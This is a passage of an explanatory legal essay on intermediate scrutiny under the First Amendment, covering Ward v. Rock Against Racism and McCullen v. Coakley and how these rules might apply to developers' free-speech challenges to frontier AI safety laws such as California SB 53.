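# Why intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means, and what that means for AI laws

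## How American courts test laws that restrict speech

Intermediate scrutiny is one of three tests American courts use to decide whether a law violates the freedom of speech. Judges apply it mostly to laws that burden speech without singling out a subject or message, such as limits on noise. The government must show that the law serves an important purpose and does not burden substantially more speech than that purpose requires. It does not have to show that it chose the least restrictive measure that would work. The Supreme Court settled that point in a dispute over loud concerts in New York's Central Park, summarized in Middle Tennessee State University's *Ward v. Rock against Racism (1989)*. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court added that the government must show that measures burdening much less speech would fail. These rules now matter for new laws that require developers of the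 most capable AI systems to guard against disasters and report on the risks.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." It limits Congress, the states (through the Fourteenth Amendment), and the government officials who write rules and bring prosecutions. Private restrictions on speech usually raise no First Amendment question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). An AI company may program its chatbot to refuse questions about elections, but a state that ordered the company to do so might have to defend the order in court. A law that makes a private company publish a statement can also violate the amendment, just as a ban on speech can.

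A company can challenge a law before being fined under it by suing the official who would enforce it and asking a judge for an injunction, an order that forbids enforcement. A preliminary injunction forbids enforcement while the case is still going on. The company can challenge the statute as a whole, which is called a facial challenge, or only as the state would apply it to that company. The Supreme Court has made facial challenges hard to win. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court disfavors them partly because they often rest on speculation about how officials will enforce a law.

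### Does the law burden speech at all?

A judge first asks whether the law burdens speech that the First Amendment protects to some degree. If it does, the judge then chooses a level of scrutiny, meaning how demanding a test the law must pass. The American Civil Liberties Union's primer *First Amendment 101* (2026) sets out the steps in that order.

In American law, speech includes talk, photographs, films, video games, creating and publishing information, an editor's choice of what to print, and some wordless acts, such as burning a flag in protest. It does not include everything a speaker does. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court held that a state could enforce a general public health rule against a building even though its occupants sold books there. A few old categories of speech, including fraud, defamation, obscenity and incitement, get little or no protection.

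Cases are harder when a law regulates conduct but also restricts some speech. A ban on destroying draft cards, for example, also stops protesters from burning them to make a point. Lawyers call this an incidental burden on speech, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the draft-card ban in 1968. Courts have since applied different tests to such burdens. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes two federal appeals court rulings, issued on the same day, in which both courts considered the burden on speech incidental. One court used intermediate scrutiny for a law that barred health care providers from performing gender transition procedures on minors or referring minors for them, while the other used the most lenient test for a law on licensing online auctioneers.

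A state cannot avoid First Amendment review by calling speech conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counselor who only talked with her clients challenged Colorado's law against "conversion therapy" for minors. Colorado argued that the law regulated treatment, a form of conduct. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. They accepted that the law might regulate conduct in other cases, such as physical interventions, but concluded that here it regulated what the counselor could say.

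### The three tests

Judges usually choose the level of scrutiny based on what the law does to speech. A law that restricts no protected speech gets rational-basis review. A content-neutral law burdens speech, but the government wrote it and can justify it without reference to what the speech says. Such a law gets intermediate scrutiny, as do most limits on advertising and other commercial speech. A content-based law, which applies to speech because of its subject or message, normally gets strict scrutiny. Much litigation is about which of these descriptions fits the law.

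Under rational-basis review, a court upholds a law if any conceivable set of facts would make it a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim. The challenger must rule out all such facts, and the government need not produce any evidence, so challengers nearly always lose.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the burden of proof moves to the government, which must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary to advance that interest. A law that regulates when, where or how people may speak (a "time, place or manner" rule) must also leave speakers other good ways to reach their audience.

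Strict scrutiny also puts the burden on the government, and the burden is heavier. The government must show that its interest is compelling and that the law is the least restrictive means of serving it, meaning that no measure less burdensome to speech would serve that interest.

The difference between an "important" and a "compelling" government interest will probably not decide many AI cases. A textbook chapter, *Contemporary Speech Doctrine and the Principle of Content Discrimination*, lists preventing loss of life and protecting national security among the interests that courts have found compelling, and saving money and improving a city's looks among those that generally fall short. Preventing mass-casualty accidents belongs in the first group. A state may find it harder to prove that the danger is real. Under either intermediate or strict scrutiny, the Congressional Research Service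 explains, a government can lose if its interest is sound in the abstract but it has no evidence of a concrete harm. To defend a law that restricts speech as a precaution, the government has to show that the problem is serious and that the law will materially help. A thin record, meaning little evidence before the legislature and the court, is an obvious weakness in a law about disasters that have not happened yet.

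The two heightened tests are very far apart in practice, by the Supreme Court's own count. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Court had only once held that a law both triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it. That law was a federal ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations, and the justices had deferred to the executive branch's view of the facts on national security and foreign affairs. A state legislature could not easily claim such deference. The count leaves out a 2015 case about judges' campaign fundraising, in which five justices said that a rule passed strict scrutiny but only four of them thought that strict scrutiny applied. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, described strict scrutiny as highly rigorous but not fatal.

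The case shows how the choice of test can decide whether a law survives. Texas had passed a law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software on their children's devices, which would burden adults less. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the age checks stand. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny and also let them stand. The majority reasoned that even if filters would protect children at least as well as age checks, that was no reason to strike down the law under intermediate scrutiny.

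Kagan described her disagreement with the majority in almost the same terms. She thought Texas's law might well pass strict scrutiny, because it is hard to keep children away from online content. But she would have required the state to interfere less with adults if it could still protect children.

Intermediate scrutiny still places some limits on laws. The Supreme Court called it "deferential but not toothless" and gave an example from the oral argument, where Texas conceded that it could not require visitors to prove their age with a sworn statement from a biological parent. Such a rule would look like an age check but would keep out many adults for no good reason.

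### Two meanings of "narrow tailoring"

Strict and intermediate scrutiny both require narrow tailoring, a close enough fit between a law's aim and its burden on speech. The term has a stricter meaning under strict scrutiny, and a reader who applies that meaning to intermediate scrutiny will misread most of the case law.

Suppose a town's residents cannot sleep because of concerts in the park, so the town caps the volume of all music there after ten at night. A band sues and proves that the town could instead have supplied loudspeakers that aim the sound away from the houses, which would keep the bedrooms just as quiet while letting musicians play as loudly as they like. Even with proof of this less restrictive alternative, the band probably still loses under intermediate scrutiny. The cap is content-neutral, and its fit is narrow enough because the nights would be noisier without it and most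 of the sound it cuts was keeping people awake. The town would probably lose if it had banned amplified music in every park at every hour, because most of that music never disturbed anyone's sleep.

Suppose instead that the town sets no volume limit but bans protest songs after ten, because the protest concerts have been the loudest. This law is content-based, so strict scrutiny applies. The town must prove that the same loudspeakers, and any other milder measure the band can plausibly suggest, would not keep the bedrooms as quiet. If it cannot prove this for every one of them, the court will strike down the ban, even if the ban has helped residents sleep.

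Under strict scrutiny, a challenger who offers a good alternative to the law wins unless the government can rebut it. The federal government lost a 2004 case over an earlier law on sexual material online because it had not ruled out that filters would protect children just as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, an alternative is at most evidence that the law burdens far too much speech. Whether a law does so depends on the facts. The *Contemporary Speech Doctrine and the Principle of Content Discrimination* chapter suggests that a ban on noisy protests within 150 feet of a school might survive, but a 1,000-foot ban might not.

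That chapter treats the least restrictive means as a requirement that strict scrutiny adds to narrow tailoring, while the Congressional Research Service treats it as what narrow tailoring means under strict scrutiny. The difference does not matter here, because on both accounts the requirement belongs only to strict scrutiny.

### Frontier AI models, and why a developer might sue

An AI model is a computer system that produces output based on the input it receives. The output may be an essay, a picture, a piece of software or a command that operates another machine. It depends on the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the outputs are good enough. The weights are the valuable part, because anyone who steals a copy and has the necessary hardware can run the model.

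A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and the law usually identifies these models by the computing power used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

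Laws like this impose safety mandates, which are legal duties to test, secure, restrict or report on a model to prevent serious harm. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the three states by the think tank AEI.

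A developer could challenge this safety regulation on free speech grounds. When the government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, and the result can depend on the level of scrutiny. Elon Musk's company xAI has already brought such a case against a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. A judge refused to block that law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California told the appeals court the law advances "an important governmental interest," which is the term courts use in intermediate scrutiny.

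If a state required AI models to refuse questions about growing dangerous viruses, a developer could argue that the outputs are speech and that the state had restricted them because of their subject. If a state barred a developer from releasing a model's weights, the developer could argue that publishing information in any form is speech. A duty to protect the weights from theft would be harder to challenge on speech grounds, because it looks much more like a duty to lock up explosives.

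A developer has good reason to make these arguments even when they are uncertain. A legislature could nearly always have chosen a milder response to AI risk, such as a shorter report, a confidential one, a voluntary standard, or liability after the harm instead of duties before it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that none of these would work as well, which is difficult because the dangers of AI are hard to measure. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means, so the state can concede that one of them might have worked and still win.

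## What Ward v. Rock Against Racism decided and why

The rule that makes such a concession safe comes from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a Supreme Court case about who would run the sound board at a rock concert. Five justices adopted the rule. Three others thought it left courts almost no way to strike down a neutral law that goes too far.

### The concerts and the city's rule

The Naumberg Acoustic Bandshell is an outdoor stage in southeast Central Park. It faces west toward the apartment buildings of Central Park West, across the Sheep Meadow, a lawn the city had set aside for reading, walking and lying in the grass. From 1979 to 1986, Rock Against Racism, an association that promoted antiracist views, held a yearly program of speeches and rock music there, with its own sound equipment and technician.

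Park users and neighbors complained about the noise from Rock Against Racism's concerts. In 1983, police officers tried to lower the volume at the sound board, the city's lawyer, Leonard Koerner, said at the Supreme Court oral argument (transcript, *Benjamin R. Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, 1989). The sponsor told the audience what the officers were doing, and a confrontation followed. Before the 1984 concert, officials warned that they would monitor the sound at the edge of the concert ground and revoke the permit if it passed set limits. The music exceeded the limits for long stretches despite repeated warnings. The city issued two citations and finally cut the power, and the audience became abusive. In 1985 the city refused a permit, then granted one after Rock Against Racism sued and agreed to follow the rules. That year's concert drew no noise complaints, according to *A Sign of the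 Times* (Shegerian, 1992), a law review article that criticizes the Court's decision.

In March 1986 the city issued the rule challenged in the case, which required everyone who performed at the bandshell to use a sound system supplied by the city and a technician hired by the city. The city was responding partly to loud concerts and partly to poor sound. Some sponsors had brought weak equipment, or technicians with no experience of outdoor sound, and audiences who could not hear properly became unruly. Some performers made up for a bad mix by turning up the volume.

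The mix is the balance among the voices and instruments, and a technician sets it on the same board that controls the volume. Rock Against Racism objected that, to control the volume, the city had put its own employee in charge of an artistic choice. Its lawyer, William Kunstler, told the justices that this was like replacing the conductor Zubin Mehta with Georg Solti because Mehta's orchestra played too loudly.

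The city had considered milder rules. It rejected a fixed decibel limit because the same level affects listeners differently depending on air temperature, the leaves on the trees and crowd size. It also rejected having its technician operate each sponsor's own equipment, which would have been unfamiliar and perhaps inadequate.

Rock Against Racism persuaded a trial judge to suspend the rule for its May 1986 concert, and people complained about the noise again. After five days of testimony, the judge upheld the rule. The judge found that everyone who had used the city's system that season had been pleased with it, for music ranging from grand opera to reggae. The judge also found that the city's technician let sponsors decide the mix and that officials spoke to the sponsor before turning the volume down.

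### The appeals court and the burned draft card

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that decision in *Rock Against Racism v. Ward* (1988). The three-judge panel agreed that the city could limit noise but held that its method had to be the "least intrusive" one reasonably necessary for the purpose. The judges suggested less intrusive methods. The sponsor's technician could run the board under orders to stay below a certain volume, or the city could install a device that limited the volume. As a last resort, officials could cut off the sound. The judges did not find that any of these methods would work, and they expressly declined to say whether any would be constitutional. They faulted the city for not showing that volume-limiting devices were infeasible.

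They drew their test from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In March 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse, hoping to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. Congress had made it a crime the year before to knowingly destroy a draft card. O'Brien argued that burning it was "symbolic speech."

Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed that the First Amendment applied and set out a formula for incidental burdens on speech. A law that imposes one is valid if it meets four conditions:

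- The government has the constitutional power to pass it.
- It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The incidental restriction on speech is "no greater than is essential" to further the interest.

The ban on destroying draft cards met all four requirements. The cards were proof that a man had registered, and they carried contact details for his draft board and a reminder to report a change of address. The government needed the cards intact regardless of what a person meant by burning one.

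By the time of *Ward*, the Court had given the last condition a weaker meaning than its wording suggests. Taken literally, the condition seems to require the least restrictive means, because a law restricts more than is essential if a milder one would work just as well. Warren himself remarked that the Court could see no alternative that would protect the cards more precisely and narrowly. But in *United States v. Albertini* (1985), the Court said that a burden is no greater than essential so long as the government's interest "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation." The Second Circuit quoted that sentence in its own opinion. A court applying this version compares the law with having no such law, and does not compare it with a milder one.

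### The holding

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the five-justice majority that reversed the Second Circuit. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but gave no reasons. Even the dissenters accepted that the rule was content-neutral, so the dispute was about narrow tailoring. Kennedy wrote that a time, place or manner rule must be narrowly tailored, but that the government does not have to choose the "least restrictive or least intrusive" way to achieve its aims. He replaced the least-restrictive-means test with other requirements.

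The government must achieve a substantial interest more effectively with the rule than without it. The complaints about Rock Against Racism's past concerts were enough to show this for the city's aim of limiting noise. The city also wanted audiences to be able to hear, and Kennedy granted that Rock Against Racism's concerts had apparently been more than loud enough. He wrote that this did not matter because a court must consider the overall problem, across all the groups that used the bandshell, and not how much the rule accomplishes in one challenger's case.

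The rule also may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Kennedy wrote that the government fails this requirement if a substantial portion of the burden on speech does nothing to advance its goals. Rock Against Racism argued that the city needed to control the volume but had taken control of the mix as well. Kennedy conceded that this argument would have had "considerable force" if the rule had seriously hurt performers' ability to get the sound they wanted, so the city might well have lost if its technician had ignored the musicians. But the trial judge had found that the rule did not seriously hurt that ability.

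The city's rule easily met the final requirement, that speakers still have ample ways to communicate. Bands could still play at the bandshell and sing whatever they liked. A quieter concert might reach fewer people, but nobody had shown that the remaining ways to reach an audience were inadequate.

Kennedy explained much of the reasoning behind these requirements in two footnotes. In footnote 6, he addressed *Boos v. Barry*, a case from the year before in which the Court struck down a ban on displaying signs critical of foreign governments near their embassies. The Court had said the ban was not narrowly tailored because a less restrictive alternative was readily available. Rock Against Racism argued that "narrowly tailored" should mean the same thing in the bandshell case. Kennedy replied that the ban in *Boos* was content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a closer fit.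 He also addressed a 1987 order in which the Court had affirmed, without an opinion, an appeals court decision that applied the least-restrictive test. He wrote that such an order endorses only the result, and that the lower court had given other grounds for it.

The dissent warned that the majority's reasoning would let a city ban leafleting because a ban is the most effective way to prevent litter. Kennedy answered in footnote 7 that such a ban would still fail, because it would suppress a great deal of speech that causes no litter, fraud or other harm. The bandshell rule, by contrast, was aimed at the source of the trouble.

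Under footnote 7, a court can measure excess burden without ranking the alternatives. Suppose that 5 of every 100 leaflets end up as litter. A ban on leaflets would prevent that litter, but 95 percent of the leaflets it suppressed would have been harmless, so it would burden substantially more speech than necessary. If 95 of every 100 became litter, the ban might pass this part of the test, even if the city could have solved the problem with more trash cans. The bandshell rule also applied to performers who had never been too loud, but it survived because, on the trial judge's findings, it hardly burdened them.

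### How settled was the rule?

Kennedy presented all this as established law and relied on three recent cases. The most important was the Supreme Court's *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984). The National Park Service had allowed a group to set up symbolic tent cities on the National Mall and in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, to call attention to homelessness, but would not let the demonstrators sleep in the tents. An appeals court ruled for the demonstrators by six votes to five, partly because the Park Service could have limited the number of tents or campsites instead, according to Jon Tasso's law review comment *Restoring Less-Speech-Restrictive Alternatives After Ward v Rock Against Racism* (1997).

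The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Byron White assumed that sleeping in the tents was a form of expression. He wrote that it was enough that the parks would suffer more harm without the ban on sleeping. He acknowledged that banning the tents and the all-night vigils outright might have protected the parks better and less clumsily. The Court therefore upheld a rule that was neither the mildest one available nor clearly the most effective. White also wrote that the *O'Brien* test differs little, if at all, from the test for time, place or manner rules, which is why Kennedy could say that the Second Circuit had misread *O'Brien*.

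The other two cases were weaker support. *Regan v. Time, Inc* (1984) concerned a federal law that let publishers print pictures of money only in black and white, and only if they were much smaller or larger than real money. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Regan v. Time Inc*, White compared the size and color limits to limits on loudness and considered them reasonable rules about the manner of speech. Kennedy quoted his statement that looking for less restrictive alternatives "has never been a part of the inquiry" into such rules. But only three other justices had joined that part of White's opinion, so it lacked a majority. *Albertini* had a majority, but it concerned a man who went back onto a military base in Hawaii after officials had barred him. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the *Ward* dissent, objected that a military base, unlike a park, is not a place that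 the public has traditionally used for free expression.

Older cases supported Marshall. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), the Court struck down bans on handing out leaflets in the street. A ban was the most effective way to prevent litter, but the Court reasoned that cities could punish the people who littered instead. Four years later, the Court rejected a ban on distributing leaflets door to door because the city could punish fraud directly. Both decisions are also consistent with Kennedy's footnote 7, since most leaflets did no harm, but in both the Court had discussed milder alternatives.

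Lower courts had also found the law unclear. Shegerian notes that in the early 1980s one appeals court required the least restrictive means, while another accepted a rule as narrowly tailored if speakers had ample other channels. *Clark* gave Kennedy good support for not requiring the least restrictive means, but his claim that the Court had never required them was weak.

### Why drop the requirement?

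Kennedy explained the rule briefly, largely in words borrowed from these cases. His reasons are separate, and some are better than others.

One reason the Court did not require the least restrictive means is that a judge can always imagine a milder option. Kennedy criticized the Second Circuit for "sifting through all the available or imagined alternative means" of controlling the volume. A challenger needs only one such option, and can propose an untested one years later. Koerner complained that the appeals court had settled on a hypothetical solution that neither side had suggested.

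The mildest option can also be hard to identify. The Second Circuit treated pulling the plug as a reasonable last resort. In the Supreme Court argument, Koerner said the trial judge had considered it the most restrictive measure because it ends the concert. One of the justices told Kunstler it was more extreme than what the city had done.

Kunstler's alternatives also included a volume limiter, a separate volume control, enforcement of noise ordinances and a negotiated decibel level, but he had trouble saying which of them would be constitutional. He agreed that the city could constitutionally operate a separate volume control, then took it back. He said bands might install the limiter voluntarily, but the state could not require it. If the challenger's own lawyer could not say which milder rules were constitutional, city officials could hardly have known when they were writing theirs.

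But some of the alternatives in *Ward* already existed. Marshall pointed out that the National Park Service, which had experience with thousands of events, monitored the sound at the edge of the crowd, talked to the sponsor and turned off the power if necessary. New York already had a noise ordinance and had chosen not to enforce it. Koerner told the justices that Rock Against Racism had not paid its summonses and that enforcement was impractical against a nonprofit group that appeared once a year. He also said, "We don't deny that there could have been other alternatives." The difficulty of dealing with imagined options is a good reason to disregard speculation, but the majority's rule also covers methods that another agency relies on, where that reason is much weaker.

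Another reason is that agencies know more than judges about managing such problems. Kennedy quoted White's statement in *Clark* that judges lacked the competence "to judge how much protection of park lands is wise." Kennedy thought the Second Circuit's alternatives reflected only a disagreement with the city about how much to control the volume and how to do it. His argument has some merit, because the city's staff knew that foliage and crowd size change how sound travels, and an appeals judge reading a trial record might not think of that.

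Marshall answered that the Park Service also had expertise, and used the methods that the city called impracticable. If courts defer to whichever agency wrote the rule, they may accept opposite judgments from two sets of experts. Tasso adds that park officials have an incentive to overregulate, because people who want a quiet park are more numerous and influential than people who want to demonstrate in one, who are often poor and badly organized. Officials may therefore give too little weight to speech, even if they know a great deal about noise. Their expertise is a good reason to trust them about what works, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much speech a city should give up for a small improvement.

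Footnote 6 also rests on the idea that neutral rules carry less risk of censorship, which Kennedy mostly took for granted. When a law singles out a message, judges have reason to suspect that officials dislike the message, and requiring the least restrictive means helps to expose that motive. Judges have less reason to suspect this when a rule about concert sound applies equally to opera, salsa and rock.

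Officials can still use a content-neutral rule to suppress speech they dislike. Tasso imagines a town that dislikes Jehovah's Witnesses and bans all leaflets instead of banning the Witnesses' magazine. Marshall worried that officials who call music too loud may simply dislike it, and he cited the music writer Nicolas Slonimsky's remark that "new music always sounds loud to old ears." Kennedy replied that the city's rule, properly read, forbade officials to vary the volume because of a performer's message.

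A neutral rule adopted in good faith can also silence many people. Tasso quotes the law professor Geoffrey Stone's example of an imaginary statute that forbids everyone to make speeches, distribute leaflets, publish newspapers or operate a broadcasting station. It favors no message, but it would destroy public debate. The statute would certainly fail Kennedy's test, because most of the speech it bans does no harm and people would have no other way to communicate. The lower risk of censorship justifies a more lenient test for neutral laws, but how lenient the test can safely be depends on whether courts can still recognize an excessive burden. Marshall thought the majority had made it nearly impossible for them to do so.

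### Marshall's dissent and the majority's answers

Marshall, joined by Justices William Brennan and John Paul Stevens, complained that any gain in effectiveness would now be enough to uphold a rule, even one that advanced the government's interest "only in the slightest," because courts would no longer weigh the extra burden on speech against the extra benefit.

Suppose one noise rule would cut complaints by 90 percent and a much harsher one would cut them by 92 percent. Marshall would have a court ask whether the extra two points justify the additional loss of speech. Under Kennedy's test, the city may choose the harsher rule as long as no substantial part of the burden on speech fails to serve the city's goal. Marshall's approach was in one respect more demanding than strict scrutiny usually is. Under strict scrutiny, an alternative generally has to work about as well as the law for a court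 to strike the law down. Marshall would have let a court do so even if the alternative were somewhat less effective, as he thought the Court had done in the leaflet cases.

Kennedy never said how large the gain must be, so Marshall described the new test accurately. Whether the gain in *Ward* was slight is less clear. According to Koerner, the bandshell hosted 50 to 60 concerts under the new system in 1986, and the only trouble came from Rock Against Racism, which had the judge's permission to use its own equipment. Kunstler replied that the record contained just three letters of complaint, one of them from the writer Isaac Asimov. The quiet 1985 concert suggests that a volume limit could work when the group cooperated, but the 1984 concert shows that it could fail without that cooperation. The majority did not have to resolve these questions, because the city won if its rule worked better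 than having no rule.

Marshall's other objection was to the majority's method. The majority told courts to strike down rules that burden substantially more speech than necessary, but also to defer to the city on how much control was appropriate and how to achieve it. Marshall was "at a loss to understand" how a court could decide whether a rule burdened too much speech without examining those questions itself.

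Kennedy's best answer is footnote 7, under which a court counts the harmless speech that a rule suppresses. This works well for leaflets, because a court can easily tell which ones become litter. It works less well when all the speech contributes a little to the problem. If the city had capped the volume so low that only the first ten rows could hear, every reduction would still have made the Sheep Meadow a little quieter, so the musicians could not have objected under footnote 7. They would have had to rely on the requirement of ample alternative channels, or persuade the court that "substantially more than necessary" also covers rules that go too far in pursuit of a real benefit.

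Marshall also questioned the city's defense. If its technician always followed the performers' wishes about the mix, it was hard to see why the city needed its own technician at the board. If it did need one, he suspected that the technician was not following all their wishes. Koerner said that two technicians sitting side by side would quarrel, as the police and the sponsors had in 1983. But the city already let a performer's technician sit beside its own to direct the mix, and when a justice asked why that would not cause the same quarrels, Koerner conceded that it might. The majority relied on the trial judge's findings and did not address this problem. Marshall also considered the rule a prior restraint, meaning one that lets officials forbid speech before it happens, and Kennedy disagreed.

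### What critics made of it

A week after *Ward*, the Court applied a similar rule to commercial speech in *Board of Trustees v. Fox*. Scholars soon argued that narrow tailoring had disappeared. Shegerian wrote that the Court had "effectively deleted" it from the test for time, place and manner rules. According to Shegerian, courts in the older cases considered how far a law restricted speech it was not aimed at, and the newer standard appeared not to require this at all. That overstates what *Ward* held, because footnote 7 of the opinion addresses exactly this problem, but it more accurately predicted what many lower courts would do.

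Five years later, Tasso found that nearly all the federal appeals courts upheld a neutral rule once the government showed that the rule advanced a significant interest. In a 1991 case about a ban on standing in the road to ask drivers for donations, the court saw no need to weigh the eight-point plan that the challengers' expert had presented for doing it safely. In 1990 the Second Circuit, now following the Supreme Court's instructions, upheld a ban on amplifiers on New York subway platforms. A street musician had proposed that the transit authority limit amplified music to 85 decibels and enforce the limit with meters. The court said such alternatives "ha[d] no part" in its review.

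The subway case shows how courts could follow one half of *Ward* and neglect the other. The proposed limit was evidence on whether the ban was too broad, because it drew attention to musicians who used amplifiers quietly but were still silenced. The transit authority had found that amplified players routinely exceeded 85 decibels, so perhaps there were few such musicians and the ban would have survived. But according to Tasso, the court deferred to the authority once the authority had shown its interest in the ban.

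The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the same opinion differently. In 1995 it considered a Hare Krishna group's challenge to a Park Service ban on asking for donations on the National Mall. The court observed that people could ask for money within the area of a permitted event without spoiling the Mall for anyone else. The Park Service could have confined solicitation to certain places or regulated how people did it, so a complete ban burdened substantially more speech than necessary. The court used these milder options to see how much harmless speech the ban had suppressed, but the government did not have to choose the mildest one.

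Tasso thought that the two halves of *Ward* contradicted each other and proposed a clearer rule, that courts should examine less restrictive alternatives whenever the government bans an entire medium of speech, such as leaflets or solicitation, throughout a park or similar area. Under that rule, courts would have had to look more closely at the subway amplifier ban. The rule would not help musicians who faced a very low volume cap, because a cap leaves the medium legal even if listeners can barely hear it.

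## What McCullen v. Coakley requires the government to show

Most of the appeals courts that Tasso studied enforced the part of *Ward* that requires deference to officials. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court enforced the part that bars a law from burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics, although the majority considered the law content-neutral. The state had not shown that measures burdening much less speech would fail. A federal appeals court had upheld the same law under *Ward*.

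### The clinics and the painted lines

Massachusetts first restricted speech near clinics in 2000, after clashes there between opponents and supporters of abortion rights. Within 18 feet of a clinic's entrance or driveway, nobody could come within six feet of another person, without consent, to hand them a leaflet, show them a sign or offer counseling. Legislators modeled this rule on a Colorado law that the Supreme Court had upheld in *Hill v. Colorado* (2000). A separate section of the Massachusetts law made it a crime to knowingly block anyone from entering or leaving a clinic.

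The police found the six-foot rule hard to enforce. Captain William Evans of the Boston police told legislators in 2007 that the area outside the city's Planned Parenthood clinic was as crowded as "a goalie's crease." Officers could not easily tell whether a protester had approached a patient deliberately or whether the patient had consented. They had made no more than about five arrests, and the few prosecutions had failed. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, played a video of apparent violations and asked for a fixed zone that protesters could not enter. Evans said such a zone would "make our job so much easier."

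Massachusetts's 2007 law made it a crime to knowingly stand on a public street or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, exit or driveway during business hours. A first offense carried up to three months in jail. Painted arcs and signs marked these buffer zones. The law exempted people entering or leaving the clinic, people passing by on their way somewhere else, police and other public workers, and clinic employees and agents doing their jobs.

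Eleanor McCullen and most of the other plaintiffs practiced what they called sidewalk counseling. McCullen would say good morning to a woman approaching the Boston clinic and offer her literature and help. The counselors wanted to persuade women not to have abortions, and they thought a calm voice and eye contact worked much better than signs and shouting. They testified that together they had persuaded hundreds of women.

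The Boston zone closed 56 feet of sidewalk to the counselors. McCullen often could not tell patients from passersby until the patients had entered the zone. If she had started a conversation, she had to stop at the painted border, which she thought made her look suspicious. Another counselor, Jean Zarrella, estimated that she had had about 100 successful interactions before the zones and none since. At the clinics in Worcester and Springfield, where most patients arrived by car, the zones left counselors too far from the driveways to offer leaflets to drivers as they turned in. Nancy Clark said that one woman in 100 would cross the street in Worcester to speak with her.

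These figures were the counselors' own estimates, and the zones did not stop all counseling. McCullen said she had persuaded about 80 women since 2007, though she was reaching "far fewer people." Massachusetts did not refute the testimony but argued that the counselors could still chant and hold up signs outside the zones. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in the majority opinion that they were not protesters. If patients could see and hear only angry opponents of abortion, he wrote, the zones had stifled the counselors' message. The counselors had lost their two main ways of reaching patients, conversation and leaflets, whereas the musicians in *Ward* could still make the sound they wanted.

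### Why the majority called the law neutral

Roberts first decided whether the law was content-based, because that determined the level of scrutiny. Massachusetts did not claim that the law could pass strict scrutiny.

Roberts rejected the counselors' argument that the law was content-based because it applied only at abortion clinics. A person broke the law by standing in the wrong place, even silently, and the police did not have to examine what anyone said. He accepted that the law would inevitably restrict speech about abortion more than speech on other subjects, but the state could justify it without reference to what people said. The law's stated aims were public safety, access to health care and clear sidewalks and roads, and a crowd can block a doorway whether people are loitering or protesting.

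Roberts also explained that the law would not have been content neutral if the state had justified it by harms arising from "the direct impact of speech on its audience" or from listeners' reactions. Patients' offense or discomfort at the counselors' words, for example, would not have given Massachusetts a content-neutral reason to restrict them. The state's actual concerns were content neutral because a large crowd obstructs a sidewalk whether or not anybody reacts to what the crowd is saying.

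The counselors replied, reasonably, that crowds can obstruct any building, so a state concerned only with obstruction might have protected them all. Roberts answered that states may address the problems they have, and Massachusetts had a record of crowding, obstruction and even violence outside abortion clinics, but apparently no similar recurring problem elsewhere. He added that legislatures should be encouraged to choose the option that restricts less speech. If courts treated every narrow law as evidence of censorship, a cautious legislature would have to close more sidewalks to show that censorship was not its aim.

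The counselors also objected to the exemption for clinic employees and agents. The Boston clinic sent escorts to walk patients through the zone, and the counselors testified that some escorts had told patients not to listen and had called the counselors crazy. If the law let one side talk about abortion inside the zone and excluded the other, it would favor a viewpoint. Roberts read the exemption to cover only acts that the clinic had authorized, such as a maintenance worker shoveling snow or a guard patrolling the door. Nothing in the record suggested that any clinic had authorized its staff to discuss abortion in the zones. If one did, the counselors could challenge the law as applied at that clinic.

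### How the law failed anyway

Roberts began the tailoring analysis by repeating *Ward*'s rule and the limits Kennedy had placed on it. He then gave a new reason to take those limits seriously, which was that governments suppress speech not only because they dislike the message but also for convenience, since silencing people is sometimes "the path of least resistance." Kennedy had relied on precedent and on deference to officials' reasonable judgment about the best method, but officials who restrict speech only because it is easy have a weaker claim to that deference.

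Roberts wrote that the zones clearly served the state's interests. That would have ended the case in most of the appeals courts in Tasso's study, but Roberts also considered what else the state could have done. He noted that nobody had identified another state with fixed zones around abortion clinics, although five localities had them. That did not make the law invalid, but it raised the concern that Massachusetts had passed over milder options too readily.

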